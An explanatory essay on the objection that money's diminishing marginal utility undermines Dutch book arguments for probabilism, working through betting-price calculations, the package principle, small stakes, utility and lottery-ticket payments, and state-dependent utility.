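# The Diminishing Value of Money as an Objection to Dutch Book Arguments

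## Why might the odds a person accepts differ from what she believes?

A Dutch book argument aims to show that a person's degrees of belief ought to obey the laws of probability. The argument is that someone whose beliefs break those laws will, on certain assumptions, accept a set of bets that together lose her money whatever happens. Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher and mathematician, mentioned the idea in passing in his 1926 essay "Truth and Probability", and the Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti developed it in the 1930s. One of the oldest objections is that an extra dollar matters less to a person the more dollars she has. The price she will pay for a bet therefore depends on her finances as well as on how likely she thinks the event is, so nobody can infer her degree of belief from the price alone.

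Philosophers represent a degree of belief, or credence, as a number from 0 to 1, where 1 is certainty that a proposition is true. A bet on a proposition pays a fixed sum, the stake, if the proposition is true, and nothing otherwise. The betting quotient is the price of the bet divided by its stake, so someone who pays $40 for a bet with a $100 stake bets at a quotient of 0.4.

Philosophers use bets to measure credences because credences are hard to observe directly. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* compares this to weighing a lump of iron by balancing it against standard kilograms. On this view, a person's credence is measured by the price at which she would be equally willing to buy or sell a bet. If that price is 70 cents for a bet that pays $1 if a claim is true, her credence in the claim is 0.7.

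### From a sure loss to a rule about belief

The laws of probability say that no proposition has a probability below 0, that a tautology has probability 1, and that the probability that either of two incompatible propositions is true is the sum of their probabilities. Credences and betting quotients are coherent if they obey these laws. Since it must either rain tomorrow or not, coherent betting quotients for rain and for no rain add up to 1.

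Suppose someone's quotients are 0.6 for rain and 0.6 for no rain. With stakes of $1, she pays 60 cents for each bet, $1.20 in all, and exactly one pays out.

| Her net result | If it rains | If it stays dry |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on rain, price $0.60 | +$0.40 | −$0.60 |
| Bet on no rain, price $0.60 | −$0.60 | +$0.40 |
| Both bets | −$0.20 | −$0.20 |

This is a Dutch book, a set of bets that together lose money for one side however things turn out. Quotients of 0.4 and 0.4 would also guarantee her a loss, because the bookie would then buy both bets from her for 80 cents and collect $1.

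By the Dutch book theorem, the same can happen to anyone whose betting quotients are incoherent. *The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments* (2013), a post on the blog M-Phi, presents de Finetti's geometrical explanation. One axis of a graph gives the quotient for rain, and the other gives the quotient for no rain. The rainy world is the point (1, 0), the dry world is (0, 1), and the coherent quotients are exactly the points on the straight line between them. The point (0.6, 0.6) lies off the line, and the nearest point on it is (0.5, 0.5). The gap is 0.1 on each axis, so the book is made by having her buy bets on both propositions at equal positive stakes. For a point below the line, the gap is negative and she sells the bets instead.

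In 1955, John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman independently proved the converse Dutch book theorem, which states that no finite set of bets can guarantee a loss to someone whose betting quotients obey the probability axioms. Without this theorem the Dutch book argument would be weak, since obeying the axioms might not protect her from a sure loss.

All of this is mathematics about bets. To get from there to a conclusion about belief takes further premises, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* and Hájek, in *Dutch Book Arguments*, lay out much the same route:

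1. If a person has credence q in a proposition, a bet on it at quotient q is acceptable to her in either direction, as buyer or as seller. (This is the step under attack.)
2. Bets that are acceptable one by one are acceptable together.
3. By the theorem, then, a person with incoherent credences finds acceptable a set of bets that is certain to cost her money.
4. Credences that expose a person to such a loss are irrational.

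The conclusion is probabilism, the view that rational credences obey the axioms of probability.

Pettigrew (2018), in *On the Expected Utility Objection to the Dutch Book Argument for Probabilism*, precisely states the premise linking credence to price, which he calls Ramsey's Thesis. For a bet with a positive stake, a person must buy if the price is below her credence times the stake, must refuse if it is above, and may do either if the two are equal. Pettigrew assumes for the sake of discussion that the bettor is risk-neutral and that her utility rises linearly with money or some other quantity, though he says neither assumption is realistic.

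The old method of measuring a person's belief was to propose a bet and see what odds she would accept. Ramsey thought this method was fundamentally sound, but he also called it "necessarily inexact", and the first reason he gave was the diminishing marginal utility of money.

### One credence, two prices

Utility measures how much a person values an outcome, and expected utility is the average utility of the possible outcomes, weighted by her credences. The mathematician Daniel Bernoulli introduced the notion to address a puzzle about a coin game. Someone tosses a fair coin until it lands tails. The prize is £2 if that happens on the first toss, and it doubles with each further toss. The average payoff is infinite, yet few people would pay much to play. Bernoulli proposed that utility grows as the logarithm of wealth, so that doubling a person's wealth adds the same amount of utility however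 much she has. On that assumption, according to *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, a person with £1,000 should pay at most £10.95 for the game.

A bettor has $1,000, logarithmic utility and a credence of 0.5 that it will rain tomorrow. Rain itself doesn't change what a dollar is worth to her. A bookie offers her a bet that pays $1,000 if it rains and nothing otherwise, so her expected payoff is $500. What is the most she will pay for it?

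Call the price b. If she buys and it rains, she ends with 2,000 − b dollars; if it stays dry, with 1,000 − b. At her highest acceptable price, buying and declining have the same expected utility:

0.5 ln(2,000 − b) + 0.5 ln(1,000 − b) = ln 1,000

Doubling both sides and turning the sum of logarithms into a product gives

(2,000 − b)(1,000 − b) = 1,000,000

and the solution that leaves her with money in both cases is b = 1,500 − 500√5, or about $382.

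Suppose instead that she sells the bet, taking a price s now and paying out $1,000 if it rains. She ends with s dollars in the rain and 1,000 + s if it stays dry, so her lowest acceptable price satisfies

s(1,000 + s) = 1,000,000

which gives s = 500√5 − 500, or about $618.

Her credence is 0.5 throughout, but she neither buys nor sells the bet at any price between $382 and $618. She refuses to buy at $500 because she would end up with either $1,500 or $500, and since her utility is logarithmic, that prospect is worth only as much to her as having $866 for certain. The $500 she might lose matters more to her than the $500 she might win. The textbook gives a smaller version of this case, with £1 of wealth, a £1 stake and a price of 40p. Buying has slightly lower expected utility than keeping the pound, so the right answer is to refuse, even though the bet pays 50p on average.

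The two prices add up to the stake because selling a bet on rain for $618 leaves her exactly where buying a bet on no rain for $382 would, with $618 if it rains and $1,618 if it does not. So $382 is also the most she will pay for a bet on no rain. An observer who takes her buying prices for her credences will assign her 0.382 for rain and 0.382 for no rain, and conclude that her beliefs are incoherent because these add up to only 0.764. Her actual credences are 0.5 and 0.5, which add up to 1 and are coherent.

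A bookie cannot use the apparent incoherence to guarantee a profit, as long as she judges each bet from her present $1,000. The point (0.382, 0.382) lies below the line of coherent quotients, so the geometrical recipe requires her to sell both bets at $382. She would take in $764, owe $1,000 and lose $236. But she wants $618 to sell a bet and will only buy at $382. If the bookie sells her both bets at that price, she pays $764 for a certain $1,000. She never buys a bet for more than its average payoff or sells it for less, so each trade has an expected profit in dollars of at least zero. The expected profit on any collection of trades is the sum of the separate ones, so it is also at least zero, and the collection cannot lose money in every possible outcome. The textbook proves the converse theorem the same way, and the reasoning applies to anyone with coherent credences for whom money has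 diminishing marginal utility.

Another standard explanation for a gap between buying and selling prices is that the person's belief is imprecise. *Possibilistic inferential models* (2025), a review, illustrates this with a collection of different dice. Someone who does not know which die will be rolled should base her buying price for a bet on a six on the lowest probability of a six among the dice, and her selling price on the highest. The logarithmic bettor has no such uncertainty about the chances. But an observer who knew only her prices, $382 and $618, could not distinguish her from someone who thinks the probability of rain lies anywhere between 0.382 and 0.618.

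There is nothing wrong with her attitude to money either. Schwarz remarks in *Spelling out a Dutch Book argument* that a person with perfectly rational beliefs need not care about money at all. Hájek argues that if credences simply are betting prices, then credences that fail to add up are reasonable whenever such prices are, and probabilism is false. But if credences and prices are only loosely connected, a proof that prices must be coherent does not show that credences must be.

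### Bets that are worth less together

The flattening of her utility does damage at another step too. Suppose she has bought the bet on rain at her top price of $382. She now stands to have $1,618 if it rains and $618 if it does not, a prospect exactly as good to her as the $1,000 she began with. The bookie offers an identical second bet at a price c. She will pay up to the point where

(2,618 − c)(618 − c) = 1,000,000

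which is about $204. The pair is therefore worth $586 to her, although each bet on its own is worth $382 and twice $382 is $764. A bet on no rain, meanwhile, has become more attractive. Alongside the bet she already holds it would guarantee her $1,000, so she would now give up to $618 for it.

The package principle, the assumption that bets acceptable one by one are acceptable together, fails here. *The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments* includes it in the argument's opening premise, as the rule that a person who ought to pay X for one bet and Y for another ought to pay X + Y for both. Most Dutch books need this principle because they consist of several bets.

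Frederic Schick's central objection in "Dutch Bookies and Money Pumps" (1986) is that the value of a combination of goods, including bets, need not be the sum of their separate values. A person may have one price for a bet on p, another for a bet on q, and a price for the two together that is not their sum. If she is offered the whole book, she can consult her price for the whole, see the loss and decline without contradicting herself.

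The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a man who has $4 and needs $2 for the bus. He would happily risk $2 on either of two bets for the chance of winning enough to buy a newspaper for the ride, but he would not take both, since he might then have to walk home. In Hájek's example, by contrast, two bets are worth more as a pair than separately, because the winnings from each are too small to buy a bus ticket but together would pay for one.

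Armendt (1993) gives the most careful reply in *Dutch Books, Additivity, and Utility Theory*. He holds that the bookie and the sure loss only dramatize a flaw already present in the person's attitudes. He calls this flaw "divided-mind inconsistency", which means giving two different evaluations to the same thing. When p and q cannot both be true, a pair of bets on p and on q with equal stakes pays exactly what a single bet on "p or q" pays, so it would be absurd to price the pair and the single bet differently. Armendt grants that this does not yet show that the pair must be worth the sum of its parts. The natural reason to deny that it is worth the sum is that a compounded loss hurts more than its components added up, but he replies that someone who thinks so should already have objected to the idea that betting quotients stay the same when the stakes double. He concedes that he has not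 proved that value is additive, but considers it a fair assumption for an argument meant as an illustration, because it "recognizably" often holds.

The logarithmic bettor's prices support Armendt's view that the failure of bets' values to add up and their sensitivity to stakes are the same phenomenon. She would pay $382 for one $1,000 bet on rain but only $586 for two, which together are a single $2,000 bet, so her betting quotient falls from 0.382 to 0.293. When payoffs are in dollars, a combination of bets can also be worth more to her than the sum of its parts. She values $1,000 bets on rain and on no rain at $382 each on their own, but at $1,000 as a pair. Armendt thought plausible cases of this kind were hard to find, and he offered none beyond a remark about overpaying for broad insurance.

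Whether "often" is good enough depends on how someone uses the argument. Hájek doubts that it is enough for probabilism, on which every violation of the axioms is irrational, including any confined to propositions where bets interfere with one another. Armendt says explicitly that he is not trying to measure anyone's beliefs or define them by betting odds. He allows that for measurement it would matter a good deal whether the stakes fall within a suitable range, and he sees advantages in bets that pay in quantities of value instead of dollars.

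## Can smaller stakes, or bets paid in utility, repair the argument?

The bettor who would buy the bet on rain at $382 and sell it at $618 faced a stake as large as her whole wealth. The oldest repair is to make the stake smaller.

### Betting for less

Her utility curve bends, but any smooth curve is nearly straight over a short stretch, and along a straight line each dollar is worth as much as the next. With a $10 stake, her highest buying price b satisfies

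(1,010 − b)(1,000 − b) = 1,000,000

which gives b ≈ $4.99. Her lowest selling price is about $5.01.

| Stake | Buys at | Sells at | Betting quotients |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $382 | $618 | 0.382 and 0.618 |
| $100 | $48.75 | $51.25 | 0.488 and 0.513 |
| $10 | $4.99 | $5.01 | 0.499 and 0.501 |

For modest stakes, a person with credence p will pay about pS − ½Ap(1 − p)S² for a bet with stake S. A measures how sharply her utility curve bends at her present wealth; for logarithmic utility it is 1 divided by that wealth. The second term is the distortion, and it shrinks with the square of the stake. Her betting quotient is the price divided by the stake, so cutting the stake tenfold brings the quotient about ten times closer to her credence.

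De Finetti relied on small stakes. Kadane and Winkler (1987), in *De Finetti's Methods of Elicitation*, describe his "hypothesis of rigidity", which lets anyone measuring probabilities ignore the curvature of a person's utility as long as the payoffs are small, though they think it needs a further condition about the rest of her fortune. Angelini and Maturo (2016), in *The Monetary Scale and the Scale of Utility*, hold that the additivity of prices is exact, because the definition of a price already assumes someone neutral towards risk, and they switch to a scale of utility when the sums are considerable for the person concerned. But their definition doesn't establish how close an actual bettor is to being neutral towards risk.

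Using smaller stakes also works only if the utility curve is smooth. Hájek mentions someone who needs $1 to catch a bus home and will gamble at otherwise unreasonable odds to get it. If a traveller has exactly the fare, losing a single cent means she has to walk, so her utility curve isn't approximately straight at that point, however small the stakes.

Donald Gillies defends money bets in *The subjective theory* and builds small stakes into the definition of a betting quotient. A psychologist, Ms A, asks Mr B to name a quotient for some event. She chooses the stake only after he answers. It must be small relative to his wealth and can be positive or negative, so he doesn't know whether he will be buying or selling. He would name a low number if he knew he was buying and a high one if he knew he was selling.

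Stakes must still be small even when the bettor does not know which side of the bet she will take. Suppose the logarithmic bettor has a credence of 0.8 in rain, thinks she is equally likely to have to buy or sell the bet, and must name one quotient for a $1,000 stake. Her expected utility is highest at a quotient of about 0.70, because at 0.8 she would lose $800 if she had to buy and it stayed dry. With a $10 stake, her best quotient is almost exactly 0.8.

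Ramsey wrote that very small stakes spoil the measurement by introducing a "reluctance to bother about trifles". Gillies replies that Ms A can choose a stake too small to hurt Mr B financially but large enough to make him think, especially since he is cooperating with the experiment. He points out that de Finetti had his students produce betting quotients for Italian football matches.

Suppose the logarithmic bettor would pay 50 cents to avoid the nuisance of making any bet. On a $10 stake, this nuisance shifts her quotient by 0.05, far more than the curvature of her utility does. Larger stakes reduce the effect of the nuisance but increase the effect of the curvature. For a credence near one half, the combined distortion is smallest at a stake of about $63, where she buys at a quotient roughly 0.016 below her credence and sells at one roughly 0.016 above it.

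That result is respectable for measuring beliefs, and de Finetti himself regarded exact numerical credences as a useful fiction, but it is less satisfactory for probabilism. Suppose her credences in rain and in no rain are 0.515 each, adding up to 1.03, and she prices each bet separately. Her two buying quotients then add up to slightly less than 1 at the best stake and to even less at any other, so a bookie who sells her both bets makes no profit. Her beliefs are incoherent, but no pair of bets at a common stake exposes the incoherence. If she were willing to bother about trifles, a small enough stake would expose even the slightest violation.

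Small bets also add up. If she buys a hundred $10 bets on rain one after another, each time paying the most she is then willing to, she pays $4.99 for the first and only $2.77 for the hundredth. The total is $382, the same as for the single $1,000 bet. A bookie exploiting a violation of additivity needs only three bets, so with $10 bets he can keep the total stakes small. But his profit will also be small, and if he repeats the book to make her loss matter, he may leave the range in which her prices track her beliefs.

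In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on Dutch books, Susan Vineberg allows that money may approximate value well enough within some range of stakes, but observes that each such restriction leaves fewer situations in which anyone can inflict a sure loss. She also takes up Darrell Rowbottom's (2007) point that the buyer of a bet pays now and may collect later, while the seller collects now and may pay later. Small stakes do not remove this difference, because having the money in the meantime is worth something, and that value shrinks only in proportion to the stake.

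### Payoffs in units of value

One possible repair, which Hájek considers, is to make the prizes utility instead of money. Formally, this only requires reading each dollar sign in the proofs as a unit of utility. For someone whose credence in a proposition is 0.5, giving up 0.5 units to receive 1 unit if it is true has an expected utility of exactly zero, however her utility for money curves.

Such a bet is harder to make in practice. Let one unit be the utility the logarithmic bettor gains when her wealth doubles. The bookie must arrange for her to win $414 if it rains, which gives her half a unit, and lose $293 if it stays dry, which takes half a unit away. He has to know her utility function to work out these sums. Vineberg objects that utilities "are not objective commodities", and that the approach assumes, directly or indirectly, that they are additive.

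The assumption matters a good deal. Suppose her credences are 0.55 for rain and 0.55 for no rain, and she buys a one-unit bet on each at those quotients. She stakes 1.1 units in all and gets 1 back, so she should lose a tenth of a unit whatever the weather, which for her is $67. But if the bookie converts each bet into dollars separately, starting from her present $1,000, a winning bet earns her $366 and a losing one costs her $317. She is certain to win one and lose the other, so she ends up $49 richer. To inflict the loss described in the theorem, he must recalculate the dollar payoffs for the two bets as a package. Payment in utility therefore rescues the package principle only if someone keeps adjusting the prizes so that it holds.

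Vineberg grants that pragmatic rationality may require people to maximize expected utility, and so may commit someone with incoherent credences to utility bets that bring a sure loss. She denies that this commitment is necessarily irrational. Brian Hedden's separate "expected utility objection", which Pettigrew discusses, concerns whether expected utility theory requires someone with incoherent credences to bet at the odds that match them.

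### Measuring utility first

Bets in utility require a way to measure utility, and critics suspect that this makes the argument circular. Theorists infer a person's utilities mostly from her preferences among uncertain prospects, and those preferences also depend on her credences. If theorists need her credences to find her utilities, they can hardly use utility bets to find her credences.

Ramsey's way in was what he called an ethically neutral proposition, one whose truth or falsity makes no difference in itself to how much the person values anything. For most people, whether a particular coin lands heads would do. Take two outcomes, a and b, of which she prefers one, and suppose she doesn't care whether she gets a if the proposition p is true and b if it is false, or the other way round. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Frank Ramsey* gives the algebra. Writing U for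 utility and P for credence, her indifference means that

U(a)P(p) + U(b)P(not-p) = U(b)P(p) + U(a)P(not-p)

Since U(a) and U(b) differ, P(p) and P(not-p) must be equal. If they also add up to 1, each is one half.

Ramsey could use such a proposition to compare differences in value. The logarithmic bettor is indifferent between keeping $1,000 and tossing a coin that leaves her with either $2,000 or $500. So $1,000 lies halfway in utility between $500 and $2,000, and we can assign utilities of 0 to $500, 1 to $1,000 and 2 to $2,000. Her preferences about further coin tosses determine the utilities of the amounts in between.

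The last step is to measure her other credences. Suppose she would be equally happy with $1,516 for certain and with a prospect that leaves her $2,000 if it rains and $500 if it doesn't. On her scale $1,516 has a utility of 1.6, which is 80 per cent of the way from the utility of $500 (0) to the utility of $2,000 (2), so her credence in rain is 0.8. An observer who assumed that dollars measure value would have computed 0.68.

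So Ramsey's procedure is not simply circular. To compare utilities, he needs a proposition that the agent believes exactly as strongly as its negation, and he can identify one by swapping prizes, without already knowing her credences. He does have to assume that she weighs outcomes by their expected utility. His algebra also assumes the rule of probability that her credences in a proposition and its negation add up to 1, although comparing differences in value requires only that the two credences be equal.

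Gillies thinks a satisfactory measure of utility is "virtually impossible". He sees no way of comparing the pleasure of an hour's swimming with that of an hour's reading, and he calls it pure fantasy to suggest, as Ramsey does, that a person could rank all possible courses of the world. The coin tosses above are much less demanding, since the person has to rank only sums of money. But the full theory has to cover everything a person cares about, so his complaint is stronger against it.

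Hájek worries more about redundancy than about circularity. Theorists usually define utility through a representation theorem, which proves that if a person's preferences satisfy certain conditions, such as transitivity, she can be described as maximizing expected utility relative to some probability function and some utility function. Anyone who accepts those conditions as requirements of rationality already has an argument for probabilism, so the Dutch book argument becomes, in Hájek's word, "otiose". He leaves open whether an independent account of utility could avoid this problem.

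Patrick Maher, a philosopher of science, welcomes the redundancy. In *Betting on Theories* (1993) he rejects the Dutch book argument and argues for probabilism from a representation theorem instead. The theorem derives both a person's utilities and her credences from her preferences, so the shape of her utility curve is no longer an obstacle. He also does not need a package principle for bets.

This approach requires a set of axioms about preference, and Armendt doubts that they avoid the old assumption that value is additive. Expected utilities are additive, but theorists choose their axioms with that result in view. Richard Jeffrey admitted that one axiom of his own theory "is there because we need it". Someone who doubts that value is additive can doubt Jeffrey's axiom, or its counterparts in the theories of Ramsey and Leonard Savage, for the same reason. Armendt adds that even a successful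 theorem yields only a function on propositions. He suspects that its defender will rely on cases much like bets to explain why that function measures belief, so he thinks the two arguments support each other. That is a reasonable defence of keeping both, but it gives little help to anyone who rejects the assumption they share.

### Payment in lottery tickets

The British statistician Cedric Smith proposed a more practical currency in *Consistency in Statistical Inference and Decision* (1961): let the bets pay in chances of winning one fixed prize. Suppose 1,000 numbered tickets exist, a fair draw will select one of them, and its holder receives $1,000. The logarithmic bettor, who has $1,000 already, holds t tickets. Her expected utility is

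u(1,000) + (t/1,000) × [u(2,000) − u(1,000)]

The formula includes only two levels of wealth, so the shape of her utility curve between them doesn't matter. Each extra ticket raises her chance of winning the prize by a thousandth, so each adds the same amount to her expected utility.

If she starts with 500 tickets and her credence in rain is 0.5, she will trade up to 50 tickets for a bet that returns 100 if it rains, and she will sell that bet for anything above 50. A second identical bet is also worth 50 to her, and so is a bet on no rain. The gap between her buying and selling prices disappears, and the package principle holds again without anyone recalculating the prizes. With stakes of 100 tickets, she would lose 20 tickets to the earlier Dutch book against quotients of 0.6 and 0.6. That would lower her chance of winning the prize by two percentage points, although she might still win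 it.

The bettor must still judge the draw to be fair and independent of the weather, and she must treat a chance of getting a chance as a smaller chance. But this requires coherent credences about only one lottery, which is far less than a representation theorem for everything she believes.

Experiments on whether people behave this way have produced conflicting results. In *Money Does Not Induce Risk Neutral Behavior, but Binary Lotteries Do Even Worse* (1999), Reinhard Selten, Abdolkarim Sadrieh and Klaus Abbink gave subjects lotteries to choose between and to price, paying one group in money and another in tickets. The ticket group strayed significantly further from risk neutrality, and the difference grew when subjects could easily look up the expected values.

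Glenn Harrison, Jimmy Martínez-Correa and J. Todd Swarthout found the opposite in simpler experiments, where tickets produced a significant shift towards risk neutrality. In their *Eliciting Subjective Probabilities with Binary Lotteries* (2014), subjects reported probabilities under a scoring rule, which bases the reward on how close a report comes to what happens. The evidence again suggested that tickets made utility linear. Together, the results suggest that the method can work in some settings, but they don't show that a person's ticket prices can be read directly as her credences.

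### Taking the money out of the story

Another defence, which Armendt shares with Brian Skyrms, involves no real bets and treats the book as a display of inconsistency. Skyrms, following Ramsey, reads the laws of probability as conditions for evaluating betting arrangements consistently "no matter how described". The logarithmic bettor rightly passes Armendt's test for divided-mind inconsistency, because she gives a pair of complementary bets the same value under any description. Vineberg doubts that everyone who should fail the test does. A person who hasn't heard that Fermat's Last Theorem has been proved may be less than certain of it, and so violate the axioms, without evaluating anything in two different ways.

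David Christensen, in work from 1996 to 2004, tries to locate the fault in the beliefs themselves. On his view, credences "sanction" certain bets as fair, whether or not the person would make them. He then considers "simple agents", who value only money, and value it linearly. If a simple agent has incoherent credences, they sanction bets that are logically guaranteed to leave her poorer, which is worse by her own standards. Christensen concludes that her beliefs are defective, and that the same beliefs are defective in anyone. The diminishing value of money is not a problem for simple agents, so the argument depends on whether the conclusion about them extends to other people.

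Vineberg objects to that step because credences sanction a bet only in combination with preferences. The example therefore shows a defect in the simple agent's beliefs and preferences together, and the same beliefs might be harmless in someone who wants different things. She also doubts that the argument holds even for simple agents, since a simple agent surrounded by "Czech bookies", who always put the agent on the winning side of the book, would make money from being incoherent.

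Schwarz tries to close the gap by arguing that for any person with incoherent credences, there could be another with the same credences who cares only about the monetary payoff of her current transaction. If offered the Dutch book, this twin takes an avoidable sure loss while trying to get as much money as possible. Schwarz blames this loss on her beliefs. His argument relies on the principle, associated with David Hume, that any set of beliefs can be combined with any set of desires. Someone who accepts this principle cannot say that the original person's more complex desires make her credences acceptable, unless they also think that whether a belief is rational can depend on what the believer wants.

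## What if the event itself changes what money is worth?

The logarithmic bettor's prices came closer to her credence as the stake shrank, but only because rain did not change what a dollar was worth to her. Many events do change this, as when a flood damages someone's house and gives her more use for an extra dollar. A person's utility is state-dependent when the value of a prize to her depends on which event occurs. Smaller stakes do not remove the distortion this causes in her prices.

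Suppose a person has credence p in an event A. She expects an extra dollar to be worth a units of utility to her if A occurs and b units if it doesn't. She buys a bet on A with stake S at a betting quotient of r, so she gains (1 − r)S dollars if A occurs and loses rS if it doesn't. If the bet is tiny, her utility curve is practically straight over these amounts, and her expected gain in utility is

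p·a·(1 − r)S − (1 − p)·b·rS

At her fair quotient, where she would as soon buy as sell, this equals zero. The stake cancels out, leaving

r = p·a / (p·a + (1 − p)·b)

Her betting quotient r equals her credence p if a and b are equal. Otherwise the two differ, however small the stake. In terms of odds, r/(1 − r) equals p/(1 − p) multiplied by a/b.

If she has a credence of 0.01 in a disaster that would triple the value of money to her, her fair quotient is 0.03/1.02, or about 0.03. An observer who took that quotient for her credence would overestimate her credence by a factor of about three. If she has a credence of 0.5 in an event that would cut the value of money to a tenth, her quotient is 0.05/0.55, or about 0.09. As a, the factor by which the event multiplies the value of money, approaches zero, so does her quotient r, whatever her credence short of 1. Human extinction is the extreme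 case, because money would then be worth nothing to her.

The formula depends on what an extra dollar is worth in each event, not on how good or bad the event is. A football supporter who would be miserable if her team lost, but would value an extra dollar just as much as if it won, still bets at her credence.

The fair quotient for a bet against A is 1 − r, so her quotients are coherent and no bookie can make a Dutch book against her. An observer also couldn't tell that anything is wrong, because 0.09 and 0.91 look like the credences of someone who thinks the event unlikely. The problem was visible in the logarithmic bettor's buying quotients, 0.382 and 0.382, because they didn't add up to 1.

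### Money already riding on the event

In addition to de Finetti's hypothesis of rigidity, Kadane and Winkler require that the person's fortune, apart from the bets, be independent of the event.

Suppose the logarithmic bettor sells ice cream, and will have $1,000 if it stays dry but only $500 if it rains. A dollar is then worth twice as much to her if it rains. Her credence in rain is 0.5, but her fair quotient for a tiny bet on rain is two thirds, because the bet insures her against lost income. She buys at 0.665 with a $10 stake, and smaller stakes bring her closer to two thirds, not to one half.

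Paying her in Cedric Smith's lottery tickets does not solve the problem. The $1,000 prize would take her from $500 to $1,500 if it rains and from $1,000 to $2,000 if it doesn't, so winning it is worth ln 3 to her in the rain and ln 2 otherwise. A ticket gives her a chance at that prize, so it is also worth more to her in the rain. Her fair quotient in tickets is ln 3/(ln 3 + ln 2), about 0.61. Kadane and Winkler's *Separating Probability Elicitation from Utilities* (1988) shows more generally that when utility is not linear in money, lottery payments recover a person's credence if she has no other stake in the event. Bets and scoring rules also need payoffs close to zero. If she does have another stake, all three methods can misstate her credence.

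People often have such a stake in the events others ask them about. An expert may have invested money in her forecast, or her reputation may depend on it.

A bet can also make the value of money depend on the event. Suppose Alice and Bob each have $1,000 and logarithmic utility, and their credences in rain are 0.8 and 0.2. Alice pays Bob $600 for a bet with a $1,200 stake, which leaves her with $1,600 if it rains and $400 if it doesn't, and leaves Bob with the reverse. A dollar is now worth four times as much to Alice in dry weather as in rain, which exactly offsets her belief that rain is four times as likely. Her fair quotient for a further small bet is therefore 0.5, and so is Bob's. An observer who arrived after the trade would conclude that they agreed about the weather. Nau and McCardle (1991), in *Arbitrage, Rationality, and Equilibrium*, explain that when people can trade freely on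 every event, they all keep trading until their rates coincide. Kadane and Winkler called the result "startling and unreasonable".

### One bettor, two currencies

A natural remedy is to pay her in something that has the same value to her whatever happens. But an observer has to know what that is, and a person's bets may fit more than one answer. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (1990), in *When Fair Betting Odds are not Degrees of Belief*, use an example about exchange rates to ask whether the Dutch book argument provides a way to measure beliefs as well as to test whether bets are coherent.

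Tomorrow a dollar will buy 100, 125 or 150 yen. When a woman bets in dollars, with all payments made tomorrow, her fair quotient for a small bet on each rate is 1/3. She is therefore indifferent between receiving $1 if the rate is 100, $1 if it is 125 and $1 if it is 150. In yen, these prizes are 100, 125 and 150. A yen is therefore worth most to her if the rate is 100, and her fair quotients in yen must be proportional to 1/100, 1/125 and 1/150.

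| Yen per dollar | Fair quotient in dollars | Fair quotient in yen |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1/3 | 15/37 (0.405) |
| 125 | 1/3 | 12/37 (0.324) |
| 150 | 1/3 | 10/37 (0.270) |

Each set adds up to 1, so both are coherent. A bookie also can't profit by betting with her in both currencies at once, because the two sets express the same preferences. But they cannot both be her credences. If a dollar has constant value to her, her credences are 1/3 each; if a yen does, they are the numbers in the last column. If neither does, her credences may be different from both sets. Her bets alone don't settle which currency is the right one. Choosing the one she shops in would rely on information about her life, not about her bets.

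### What bets leave open

The same three statisticians proved that the problem is general. *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility* (Baccelli 2019) gives a short version of the proof. In an expected utility calculation, each outcome contributes its probability times its utility. If we replace the probability p of an event with another number q, where neither is zero, and multiply the utilities in that event by p/q, each of these products stays the same, so the choices do too.

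For example, someone with credences of 0.5 in rain and 0.5 in dry weather, and the same utility function in both, makes the same choices as someone with credences of 0.8 and 0.2 whose utilities are those of the first person multiplied by 0.625 in rain and by 2.5 in dry weather. So if utility may depend on the event, a person's preferences over bets determine only which events have probability zero. The probability function in Savage's representation theorem is unique only on the assumption that utility is the same in every event, and no choice among bets can confirm that assumption.

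Even a probability of zero inferred from someone's bets is open to doubt. In *Do bets reveal beliefs?* (2015), Baccelli imagines a visitor who asks a local expert about an election. The expert believes that a certain candidate will win, but detests him so much that she wouldn't care about any payoff if he won. She will pay nothing for a bet on him, so Savage's method assigns his victory a probability of zero. If she did pay something, the visitor could at least infer that she gave him some chance.

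Ramsey's procedure has the same gap. The choice that put the logarithmic bettor's credence in rain at 0.8 implies a credence of 0.5 if differences in wealth matter four times as much to her when it rains. Ramsey could start from a coin toss because few people value money differently after heads than after tails, but many of the events people care about do change how much they value money.

Sometimes a person's choices do reveal state-dependence. Baccelli discusses a case that Robert Aumann put to Savage in correspondence, in which Mr. Smith's wife faces an operation that will either cure her or kill her, and Mr. Smith gives each outcome a probability of 0.5. In one version, he would become more cautious about money if she died, so his utility would rise with the square root of his winnings instead of in proportion to them. For a $100 prize, he would rather bet on an event of probability 0.1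 that can occur only if she lives than on her death. For a $9 prize, he would rather bet on her death. No fixed ranking of the two events by likelihood fits both choices, so an observer can tell that the utility he gets from money depends on whether she lives.

In another version, he would enjoy everything half as much without her. His fair quotient for a bet on her death is then 1/3, at any stake. His choices satisfy all of Savage's axioms, and they are the same choices that would be made by a man who is more hopeful about the operation and whose utility would not change if she died.

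### Asking about more than bets

Savage answered by describing the prizes more fully. Mr. Smith receives "$50 and the operation has failed" rather than just "$50", and that prize has only one value. Baccelli objects that Savage's theorem also needs preferences about every assignment of prizes to events, including the impossible one that delivers "$50 and the operation has succeeded" when the operation fails. He also objects that the redescription rules out state-dependent utility by definition, though insurance economists routinely use the idea.

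Other theorists also use preferences from outside the original set of bets. Karni, Schmeidler and Vind (1983), in *On State Dependent Preferences and Subjective Probabilities*, require a person's actual preferences to be consistent with those she would have under a hypothetical probability distribution over the events. Karni and Mongin (2000), in *On the Determination of Subjective Probability by Choices*, point out that this method involves an arbitrary choice of distribution and does not guarantee a unique credence. They show that a different system, which Karni and Schmeidler designed, does. Karni and Schmeidler (2016), in *An Expected Utility Theory for State-Dependent Preferences*, generalize that system, using preferences over lotteries with given chances, where each prize combines an event with a sum of money. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane proposed a similar method, in which an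 auxiliary experiment determines both the prize and the event.

Suppose someone asks the less joyful Mr. Smith to imagine that his wife's chances are even. He says he would value an extra $50 if she lives as much as an extra $100 if she dies. Money is therefore worth half as much to him if she dies. His actual betting odds on her death are 1 to 2, and doubling them to correct for this difference in value gives even odds, so his credence that she will die is 0.5.

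Nobody can offer him these lotteries. They require him to compare prospects that come with different chances of his wife's death, but he makes any actual choice with the beliefs he already has, so the theorist must take his word for his answers. A sceptic might then wonder why the theorist doesn't just ask him for his credence. Baccelli defends the method on the grounds that part of the evidence still consists of real choices, so it finds beliefs on which the husband is prepared to act. In 2015 Baccelli held that no complete solution could rely on choices alone if the person had no influence over the event.

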